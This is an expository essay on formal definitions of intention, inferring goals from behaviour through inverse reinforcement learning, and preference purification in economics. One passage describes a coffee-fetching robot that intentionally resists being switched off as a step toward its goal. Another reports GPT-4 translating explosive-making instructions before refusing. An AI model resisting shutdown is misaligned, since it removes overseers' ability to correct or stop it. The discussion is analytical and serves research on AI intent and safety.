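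The definition uses sets of outcomes because a person can have several reasons for an action, and removing one may leave enough reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Each death is worth 50 to him, ignoring the risk of prison. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, since two deaths are worth 100 to him and one is worth only 50, and vice versa. Under a test that considered one outcome at a time, he would therefore have intended neither death. If both deaths were guaranteed, he would have no reason left to plant the bomb, so he correctly counts as intending both under the definition.

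An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. She intended to affect whether he lived, but she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also require an intended result to be the best one the agent thought possible. They admit that this sounds wrong for long shots, because we would say that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win five million dollars.

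Because the definition uses the agent's own beliefs, it also works for the gardener whose neighbour will water the lawn if he doesn't. If the gardener doesn't know about the neighbour, he thinks the lawn will go brown unless he waters it, so under the definition he waters it with the intention of keeping it green.

### Options, alternatives and variables

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner separately define when an action itself is intended. The agent must have had at least two options, and no other option can have had a higher expected utility. In reply to Davidson, they argue that the climber did not let go intentionally, because by then he had no alternative.

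That is a reasonable description of an unnerved climber, but it doesn't follow from the definition. If an observer lists holding on and letting go as the climber's options, and he would prefer to be rid of the weight, then he let go intentionally under the definition. To get the right answer, the observer must already know that he didn't choose to open his hands, which is what a solution to Davidson's problem was supposed to explain. The same difficulty arises for someone who hands over money at gunpoint. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that he acted intentionally if we count refusing and dying as an option, but not otherwise.

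The observer also chooses which alternatives to compare with what the agent did. In another example, a man can take a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, a job that pays the same and pleases his parents, or no job. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and working −1. He takes the first job, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7. Compared with having no job, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend, because he would turn the job down if both were guaranteed, but not if only one were. Compared with the other job, he intended only to impress his girlfriend, because if that were guaranteed, the other job would be worth 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9.

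Both answers are natural, one to the question of why he took a job at all and the other to the question of why he took this one. We can't fault the definition for leaving the comparison open if ordinary questions about reasons do too. But observers can't expect to agree until they state which comparison they are making.

They also have to agree on the variables. In a well-known moral puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a man can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one person and stop. Suppose he diverts it. If the model has separate variables for being hit and dying, he intends the trolley to hit the person but does not intend the death, since only the collision stops the trolley. If the model has a single variable for both, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the second model is appropriate if he could not imagine one event without the other.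 They conclude that intention depends on the model, as Kenton and colleagues concluded about agency.

### Outcomes the agent could not affect

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this definition and identify two faults in it. Their example is a program that recommends videos, with the goal of keeping the user watching. The user watches any video that is addictive or matches his taste, which is sometimes for comedy and sometimes for drama. He occasionally falls asleep with the app running, which serves the program's goal best, but the program can't make this happen.

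Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define the intended result as the best possible one. By this definition, the program intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, which it cannot influence. It does not intend him to watch while awake, even though it chose its recommendations to get him to do that.

Ward and colleagues avoid both mistakes by asking about particular circumstances. A "setting" fixes everything that the model leaves to chance, such as the user's taste and whether he falls asleep. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there is a set of outcomes that includes it, and a set of settings that includes this one, for which:

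average utility of the agent's policy ≤ average utility of some alternative policy, with those outcomes fixed in those settings as the agent's policy would have left them

Both sets must also be as small as possible. This requirement excludes the settings in which the user would have fallen asleep whatever the program recommended, because fixing that outcome changes nothing. The settings in which he watches because of the recommendation remain.

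The drug example shows what this adds. Suppose the woman's headache would sometimes have gone away without treatment, but she can't tell when. She takes the drug for the sake of relief each time and gets relief, but she intentionally causes it only on the days when it wouldn't have come anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. This should also mean that the gunman didn't intentionally cause the victim's death, provided that his model didn't include pigs as a way his shot could lead to it.

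The definition also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee may have to resist being switched off before it reaches the coffee. It could stop resisting if something else guaranteed that it would stay on, so it resists intentionally even if it attaches no value to staying on. This matters for AI safety because a harmless goal may require harmful steps.

### Tests on two kinds of program

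An observer needs to know the agent's utilities and beliefs to apply these definitions. Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version that does not require the utilities. The observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent's policy is the best available under every intervention and the agent departs from the alternative only when it gains from this.

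They first applied the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the usual levels the coin is always at the far right. Researchers had found that a program trained on these levels ran to the right-hand end even when the coin was directly in front of it. Guaranteeing the coin did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the end. A program trained with the coin in various places did change its policy, so it intended to get the coin.

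The other tests used OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user said he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 told him to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit and stopped once the user mentioned a banana, but kept hinting if he mentioned an apple.

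These are demonstrations, not a systematic study, and they depend on a judgement about whether two answers differ in meaning. In one that went wrong, GPT-4 translated a French text that explained how to make an explosive, then refused to do so when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was until the user named the explosive, in which case the extra sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have known all along, and the extra sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The first explanation would make the teaching unintentional and the second might make it intentional, but the change in behaviour does not show which is correct.

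More recent evaluations of AI agents mostly measure things other than intentional action. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys the available metrics under five headings: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and temporal coherence. Intentional action is not one of the headings, although temporal coherence includes keeping intent consistent.

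One common navigation score shows why a program's success at reaching a target doesn't establish that it intended to reach it. A program that fails to reach the target scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took, so taking 20 stets where 15 would do scores 0.75. On the usual CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, a program that ran straight to that end would get a full score for reaching the coin, even if it was indifferent to coins. The tester chooses the target, and the score measures only how efficiently the program reaches it.

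### The chairman who did not care

The formal definitions treat good and bad side effects alike, but people do not. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also affect the environment. The chairman says that he cares only about profit, not the environment, and starts the programme. Some people were told that the programme harmed the environment, and the others that it helped. Of those told about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of the others said that he helped it intentionally.

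Suppose the profit is worth 10 to the chairman and the state of the environment is worth 0. If the harm were guaranteed anyway, he would still start the programme, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he did not intend it. The same calculation shows that he did not intend the benefit in the version where the programme helps the environment. Most people agree that he did not help intentionally, but they think he did harm intentionally, which the definition fails to capture. Davidson's theory also fails to count the harm as intentional, because the chairman has no desire to harm anything.

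A looser definition would not help. Ward and colleagues note that lawyers sometimes use indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A man who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. On this definition, the chairman intended the harm, but he also intended the benefit.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow morality into their definition in one place, by suggesting that the alternatives might include whatever society considers the moral choice. In their example, a man saves one person rather than two because saving two would ruin his shoes. Under the definition, he intended to protect his shoes only if we compare his choice with saving two. This doesn't reproduce Knobe's result, because the chairman still gains 10 by going ahead rather than abandoning the programme, whether or not the harm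 is guaranteed.

One response is that people call the harm intentional in order to blame the chairman, and a definition need not match that usage. Another is that intending an outcome differs from bringing it about intentionally. Ward and colleagues draw this distinction explicitly and say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts. Both responses are reasonable, but they limit what the formal definitions achieve. Knobe's results are strong evidence that utilities and beliefs are not enough to capture the ordinary word "intentionally". Capturing it would also require observers to agree about what counts as harm, which is a moral question, though not one about whether the chairman's desires are his own.

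### Intention as commitment

The definitions so far concern something a person has done or is choosing to do, but she can also intend to do something next month. The philosopher Michael Bratman argues that such intentions differ from desires because they settle what to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may want clean teeth and believe she must go to the dentist to get them, but she will not set off until she intends to go. Once she intends to go, she can stop deliberating and plan around the appointment, but only if her intention is fairly stable.

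Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque turned this idea into a formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). Their basic notion is a persistent goal, which an agent keeps until she believes that she has achieved it or that she never can. As Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner summarise the definition, an agent intends an outcome if, roughly, she has a plan that she believes will bring it about, is justified in believing this, and did not previously intend the opposite. The logic has no utilities and cannot easily express what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

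The first Mara resolves each morning to stay at home and usually goes to the casino. Under this definition, if she gives up the goal by evening while still believing that she could stay in, it was not a persistent goal, so she never intended to stay in. If she keeps the goal but goes out because of her craving, she did intend to stay in. An observer who only sees her leave the house can't tell which of these happened, and the logic doesn't help, because it takes an agent's goals and beliefs as given.

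### Where the utilities come from

The other accounts also take the agent's goals as given. Davidson starts with a desire, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start with a utility function. Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version that doesn't require the observer to know the utilities, but it is reliable only if the agent pursues some utility function well in all circumstances and shares the observer's beliefs about the world. They are unsure how far language models meet these conditions, and Mara may not meet them any better.

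For the first Mara, the answer depends on where the numbers come from. Suppose an observer takes her at her word and gives an evening at home 8 and an evening at the casino 5. The casino was then not her best option, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition she did not go intentionally. This is hard to accept, since she puts on her coat, catches the bus and places her bets for reasons. On Davidson's theory she acts intentionally, as does Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

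The observer could avoid this result by inferring Mara's utilities from what she does. The casino would then have the higher utility, and Mara would go there intentionally. But the observer would be assuming that she chooses what she most wants, which she denies. The second Mara both says she wants to gamble and chooses to, so she gambles intentionally under all of these definitions, whether or not the observer knows that somebody implanted the wish.

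## Can behaviour show which goal an agent has?

To infer Mara's utilities from what she does, an observer must learn her policy and then find the utility function behind it. Suppose the observer has already learned her policy, and so can predict everything she will do and has nothing more to learn by watching her.

Whatever Mara does, two utility functions can be built to fit her policy. One gives 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, which makes her policy the best possible and implies that she wants to do exactly what she does. The other gives the same number to everything, which makes all policies equally good and implies that she doesn't care about anything. Her behaviour can't refute either function, and functions built in the same two ways would fit a woman who never gambled.

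McGregor and colleagues used a similar construction to show that an observer can describe any non-random system as an agent. Even if everyone agrees that Mara is an agent, the difficulty of identifying her goal remains.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and someone has to supply the reward function. That is easy for chess but hard for a task such as scrambling an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain examples of behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, meaning that in every situation the action it chooses leads to at least as much total reward as any alternative. Many reward functions meet this condition, including one that is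 zero everywhere, as Martin notes in *Lecture6 IRL*.

Ng and Russell chose among the reward functions that fit the observed policy by looking for ones under which it beats its rivals by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but the other reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the rule amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are zero or close to it.

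Later methods allow for mistakes by assuming "noisy rationality", which means that people choose better actions more often than worse ones. In the usual version, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. If Mara gambles on four evenings in five, she is four times as likely to go out as to stay in, so this model implies that the casino is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than home.

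Here too, the observer can construct a function that rewards whatever she does, by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. This gives ln 0.8 = −0.22 for the casino and ln 0.2 = −1.61 for home. Rawat and Rust point out that this always fits the behaviour perfectly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) warns that if people don't choose in this noisy way, the method still returns a reward function, but it may not be theirs, because any policy that gives every action a chance can be explained by some reward function.

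These methods can still be very useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. An earlier program correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes taken by a test group of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. But a route planner can succeed without determining whether a driver takes the river road because he likes the view or because he dislikes traffic lights.

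### What a rational agent's behaviour leaves open

Even if Mara is perfectly rational, her behaviour may fit several quite different goals. Suppose she can stay at home or take a bus to the casino, where she can either gamble or leave at once. Two observers explain her evenings with these rewards:

| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| Taking the bus | −1 | 3 |
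| Gambling | 3 | −1 |
| Leaving the casino at once | 0 | −4 |

On the first account, she puts up with the bus in order to gamble, while on the second, she loves the bus and gambles only because leaving would be worse. Both accounts assign a value of 2 to going out and gambling, −1 to going out and leaving at once, and 0 to staying in, so they predict the same behaviour.

The second account comes from the first by a method known as potential shaping. The observer assigns a number to each situation, here 4 to being at the casino and 0 to being at home. She then changes the reward for each action:

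new reward = old reward + number for the next situation − number for the present situation

(If later rewards count for less, she discounts the number for the next situation too.) The bus ride gains 4 and whatever Mara does at the casino loses 4, so the totals stay the same.

For a noisily rational agent in known surroundings, two reward functions attached to actions can differ and still produce the same behaviour only through potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents this theorem and stresses that it is "a fact about the model", so a better estimation method would not help tell the two functions apart. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to a much wider range of situations and actions, and adds that rewards for events that never occur are also undetermined.

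Behaviour shows less about an agent's goal if rewards can depend on how an action turns out. Suppose Mara wins half her bets. If winning is worth 10 and losing −4, gambling is worth 3 on average, as in the first account. It is also worth 3 if winning is worth −4 and losing 10. If she can't influence the odds and the result doesn't affect what happens next, her behaviour can't show whether she likes to win or to lose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change in rewards S′-redistribution, where S′ is the situation that follows the action.

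Skalse and colleagues argue that such ambiguity matters only when reward functions that would have produced the same data give different answers to the question at hand. Someone planning Mara's usual evening for her would choose the bus and the casino on either account in the table. On both accounts, she would also stay in if a friend's visit made an evening at home worth 3. The accounts differ if the bus route changes so that it brings her straight back home. On the first, she would stop taking the bus, since the ride alone is worth −1, but on the second she would ride it for pleasure.

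Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming the reward for one action in each situation. An observer who assumes that leaving the casino at once is worth 0, for example, has to reject the second account. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction that set the reward for giving up on a story at zero, which seems reasonable. But they call such assumptions "far from innocuous", because a wrong one still fits the behaviour perfectly and may give false predictions when circumstances change.

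### Watching in more than one environment

Instead of making that assumption, the observer could wait for the bus route to change and see what Mara does. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments is enough to recover its rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. The proof requires that actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments. Adding a constant doesn't change what the agent prefers, so this nearly answers the question.

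It is harder to infer a person's goal from behaviour when people respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of policies may not contain enough information to recover a player's exact rewards. The paper therefore looks for rewards that would lead to roughly the same responses to other players, but observing only one pair of policies may not be enough to find even these.

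All of these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. Some assume that the agent is perfectly rational, others that it is noisily rational, and those about games assume that at least some players act approximately optimally. If Mara chooses in none of these ways, the observer might see only another set of mistakes in a second environment.

### Planners and rewards

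Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. A person's skills and biases all belong to the planner. A planner and a reward function are compatible if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy the person actually follows.

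For simplicity, suppose Mara goes to the casino every evening. Three compatible pairs are:

| Planner | Reward for the casino | Reward for home |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
| Indifferent: goes to the casino whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The first Mara, who says she wants to stop, would reject all three pairs. She would say that she prefers to stay at home and pursues most of her goals competently, but gives in to a craving in the evening. This fourth pair also predicts that she goes to the casino every evening.

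Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short. It uses an indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever reward function it is given, so an observer can pair it with any reward function and still get the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

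An observer who uses probabilities still has to start with a view about how likely each planner is. Suppose she thinks Mara is equally likely to love or hate gambling, and gives the rational planner a 90 per cent chance and the perverse one 10 per cent. Once she has seen Mara gamble, the chance that Mara loves it is 90 per cent, and it stays there after a thousand more evenings of gambling because the two remaining explanations predict each evening equally well. If she had started by giving the planners equal chances, she would have learned nothing about whether Mara loves gambling.

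This matters to anyone who wants to help Mara. Suppose a helper must take her either to the casino or home, and the place she wants to go is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong choice gives her a loss of 2 compared with the right one, and a coin toss gives her an average loss of 1, whichever place she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

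They compare their result to Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. The comparison is a little loose, since what Mara wants is a fact about her. It still works if "wants" means the goal a helper should serve, because the helper then has to decide which parts of Mara's behaviour to count as mistakes.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Countless theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones (the principle known as Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference would not rule out a perverse planner, even though that explanation does not sound simple.

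They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that writes out both. Suppose the simplest compatible pair needs a million bits. A short extra instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, turns this into a program for Mara's policy. From the policy, a few more instructions produce any of three degenerate pairs:

1. a planner that always follows this policy, with a reward of zero for everything;
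2. a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else;
3. the second pair with the planner reversed, so that it seeks the lowest reward, and the rewards made negative to match.

If the extra instructions never take more than c bits, each of these pairs takes at most a million plus c bits. The sensible pair is at least as long as the simplest pair, so it can be at most c bits shorter than any of these pairs.

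The observer can do something similar to the sensible pair by reversing the sign of every reward and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs again before using them. The two reversals cancel out, so the new pair produces the same behaviour but has the opposite goal, and it is at most c bits longer. In the small table above, the pairs don't even differ obviously in length, since "take the highest" and "take the lowest" are about the same length.

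The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single symbol and every alternative is very long, and simplicity would then favour the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the extra instructions are short. This requirement is sensible because a language with the right answer built in would not help anyone find it. They acknowledge, however, that nobody has a settled account of what makes a language reasonable.

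Even in a reasonable language, where c is small, simplicity can still favour one pair over another. If an observer halves a pair's weight for every extra bit, a pair that is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. So the sensible pair could still be the simplest of all and start with much more weight than its rivals. The proof only shows that this advantage can't exceed c bits and won't grow with more observation, since all the pairs already fit.

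Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their main argument is that a sensible pair has to specify where a person goes wrong and by how much. For instance, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about mistakes, because each implies that the person either never makes one or always does. They add that judgements about rationality vary between people and cultures, and that nobody has yet found a simple procedure for extracting a sensible pair from behaviour.

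This part is weaker than the proof. If people's behaviour really does come from something like goals and a biased process for pursuing them, the shortest way to write down the policy may be to write down a sensible pair and run it, even if that pair is very complicated. The three degenerate pairs would then implicitly contain the sensible pair. The failure to find a simple procedure is only mild evidence against this possibility.

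The argument is less of a problem for simplicity in physics, although a similar one can be made there. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with the single law "whatever happens, happens" and a complete list of events. But physicists usually don't need to choose between theories that make the same predictions about every possible experiment. Mara's helper does, because the sensible pair and its reverse predict the same behaviour from her in every situation but imply opposite ways of helping her.

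Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise slow programs, but the indifferent planner takes hardly any longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but an observer could get round this by using one pair on weekdays and another at weekends.

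### Deciding what counts as a mistake

A more promising reply is to limit the kinds of irrationality the observer may attribute to people. Researchers have inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as overvaluing immediate rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann also welcome a method that starts from noisy rationality and then adjusts its model of the planner to fit the behaviour of someone with systematic biases.

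These methods can do better than assuming noisy rationality, but the result depends on which biases they allow. Mara gambled on four evenings in five, which under noisy rationality implied that the casino was worth 1.39 more to her than home. Suppose a second observer thinks that the casino's lights, which she sees on her way home from work, add 3 to its pull without making the evening better. On that assumption, home is worth 3 − 1.39 = 1.61 more to her than the casino, and she usually makes a mistake.

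The two observers could test this on days when Mara works elsewhere and doesn't pass the lights. The second observer predicts that she will gamble on only about one in six of those evenings. If she does, the first observer has to accept that the lights matter, but he could say that they remind her of something she enjoys and that her mistake is forgetting about it on the other evenings. Both observers would then predict her behaviour correctly in both environments and still disagree about on which evenings she makes a mistake. No number of environments will settle this dispute, even though two were enough to recover the rewards of an agent known to be rational.

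Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must already share some of these, since we constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree. Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance excludes the perverse planner. Assuming that they want something excludes a reward of zero for everything, and assuming that they sometimes make mistakes excludes the pair on which Mara wants precisely what she does. The two observers of the casino lights accept all three assumptions, so these cannot decide between them.

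Looking at how someone reaches a decision can also help show their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, which suggests that he has that pair. She calls his bet. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be relying on his confidence. Her algorithm would show which. She wants the money if it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, and she wants to flatter Bob if it estimates the chance from his behaviour and calls when it is low. But an observer who found the algorithm in Alice's brain would first have to work out which of its unlabelled states stood for winning.

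Asking Mara what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes them. When she says that she wants to stop, the observer may take this as a report of her rewards or as another product of a planner that misrepresents them. The observer can check whether Mara is truthful about bus times by going to the bus stop, but would need to know her wishes already to check whether she is truthful about them. Trusting what people say about their wishes, at least when they seem to have no reason to lie, is a reasonable normative assumption, but the observer still needs a rule for the evenings when Mara's actions contradict what she says.

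Measures of goal-directedness can mostly avoid this problem, but definitions that start from the agent's own utilities can't. This is why Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gave no single answer about Mara's trips to the casino. Observers can expect to reach the same verdict if they agree in advance about what counts as a mistake. Otherwise, they may disagree even when they know everything she would ever do.

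The same choice arises for the second Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann use their framework to describe a person whose behaviour someone else has overridden, for example by brain surgery. One compatible pair gives her a rational planner and a reward function that favours gambling from the moment the wish was implanted. Another keeps her old reward function but gives her a planner that stopped serving it at that moment. Both pairs fit all her behaviour before and after. Armstrong and Mindermann think any reasonable observer would consider the first reward function very unlikely to be correct. Most people would probably agree, but they would be relying on a view about where her wish came from rather than on her behaviour.

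## What does a person want when choices and words disagree?

The helper needs a rule for evenings when Mara's choices contradict what she says she wants. Economists have long looked for such rules because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people more of what they want.

Under their oldest rule, which economists call revealed preference, someone who picks one option when she could have had another prefers the one she picked, whatever she says. By this rule, the first Mara, who gambles most evenings and says she wants to stop, prefers gambling. The rule has some appeal because she gives up nothing by saying she wants to stop, but gives up time and money each evening at the casino.

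The economist Amartya Sen objected that choices reflect more than preferences. People sometimes act from commitment, which for Sen means choosing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off for it. A woman who hates committee meetings may attend one every month because she promised to, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that she enjoys them. Choices can also result from habit or error, as when a man drives to his old office on the first day of a new job without wanting to go there.

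Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that economists can treat choices either as evidence of a person's underlying objectives or as authoritative in themselves. They prefer the second approach, so the woman's attendance counts in favour of the meeting whatever her reasons were. This avoids guessing at her objectives, but it doesn't help when someone's choices change with circumstances that seem irrelevant.

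### A menu with two wordings

Bernheim and Rangel's solution is to count only the choices that never conflict. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They call a feature of the situation an "ancillary condition" if it may affect what the person chooses but is irrelevant to how good the options are for her. Examples include the order of the options, the default and when she has to decide.

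Suppose a café serves a burger, a bean stew and toast. Some days the menu describes the burger as 75 per cent lean, and on other days as 25 per cent fat. A regular customer chooses as follows:

| Dishes available | "75 per cent lean" | "25 per cent fat" |
|---|---|---|
| Burger, stew, toast | burger | stew |
| Burger, stew | burger | stew |
| Burger, toast | burger | burger |
| Stew, toast | stew | stew |

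She never takes toast when she could have the burger or the stew, so both rank above toast. But when the burger and the stew are both available, she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, so neither ranks above the other. If a friend had to order for her by this rule, he would avoid the toast but could choose either of the other two.

Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, these rankings never form a cycle. They also show that any rule that ranks more options than theirs does must contradict some of the person's choices. Ranking the burger and the stew therefore requires overruling some of her choices. If we set aside the choices she made under the "lean" wording as misled, the stew always beats the burger, but setting aside the ones she made under the "fat" wording instead reverses the ranking.

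Who should decide whether a wording is misleading? Bernheim and Rangel let an economist exclude some choices, but they want a rigorous justification for each exclusion. If the menu falsely called the burger vegetarian, the justification would be easy, because anyone could check in the kitchen. It is harder here because the "lean" and "fat" descriptions are both true and mean the same thing. A health official might say that the "fat" wording draws attention to what matters, while the cook might say that it puts people off a good burger. We could ask the customer, but her answer might depend on whether our question mentioned lean or fat.

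Observers can also disagree about which conditions are ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would change if someone else made the decision. A car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is a property of the car. The customer's hunger also affects how much she enjoys the meal, and so how good it is for her. The wording of the menu affects only the person who reads it and chooses.

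Mara's case is harder because her choice depends on when she makes it. Suppose that in the morning she would give her sister her bank card to keep herself at home, but in the evening she would ask for it back. Bernheim and Rangel note that some people trust the earlier choice because temptation has not yet distorted it, while others trust the later one because people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is close. They conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle the matter, so their rule ranks neither staying home nor going out above the other. That seems honest, but it doesn't help her sister decide whether to return the card.

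### Taking away the mistakes

Many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from standard models of rational choice, try to answer the sister. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification". The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the approach, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

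In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that this works in some cases. When several companies sell the same electricity at different prices, people often fail to find the cheapest deal because the tariffs are complicated. We can safely call that a mistake, since everyone would rather pay less for the same thing.

Most of the interesting cases have no such agreed standard. In a 1990 experiment, researchers offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked how much they would sell it back for. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. The usual explanation is that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. This explains the gap but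 leaves open whether the sellers asked too much or the choosers valued the mug too little.

In another experiment, workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. Letting today's hunger decide next week's snack is odd. But a worker who corrected for this would still have to choose between an apple and a Mars bar, and the idea of correct reasoning provides no grounds for preferring the apple.

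Infante and colleagues argue that purification implicitly assumes that a person is a rational agent with consistent preferences inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell produces the errors, and the purified preferences belong to the agent inside. Psychologists can explain why attention and hunger affect choices, but the economists who rely on the inner agent assume it is rational without explaining how it works or where its preferences come from.

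In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, so the director can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers better off by the customers' own judgement. But they also say that the customers lack well-formed preferences, so she can't simply give them what they would have chosen anyway. If the customers had no settled preference between fruit and cake before she arranged the counter, it is hard to see which of their judgements she should follow.

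Defenders can reply that purification does not require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together, and argues that purification needs only the structural kind. On this view, a person's purified preferences are a consistent version of the ones she has, and we need not suppose that part of her already holds them. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, the critics concede that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

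This answer deals with the odd psychology but doesn't settle the choice between $3.12 and $7.12. A student would be consistent if she valued the mug at $3.12 both times or at $7.12 both times. Structural rationality requires at least one of the figures to change. To say which, a defender would need something more, such as a view about whether the pain of losing a mug is a reason to keep it.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* suggests that approaches in this field differ mainly in which of two principles they use to infer what is good for people from what they choose. One principle is that a person's good does not vary with the context of the choice. The other, consumer sovereignty, treats people's choices as authoritative. When a change of wording reverses a choice, an economist can't apply both principles to that choice. Treating every choice as authoritative would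 mean that the burger is better for the café's customer on some days and the stew on others, though only the menu has changed.

### When more use means less satisfaction

Some theorists avoid the problem by stating at the outset which part of the person counts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, do this in a model of online platforms. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

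In their model, a user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a thoughtful side, "system 2". She sees a series of items, such as videos. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and she goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also costs W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. The averages for a visit are:

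items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

satisfaction = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

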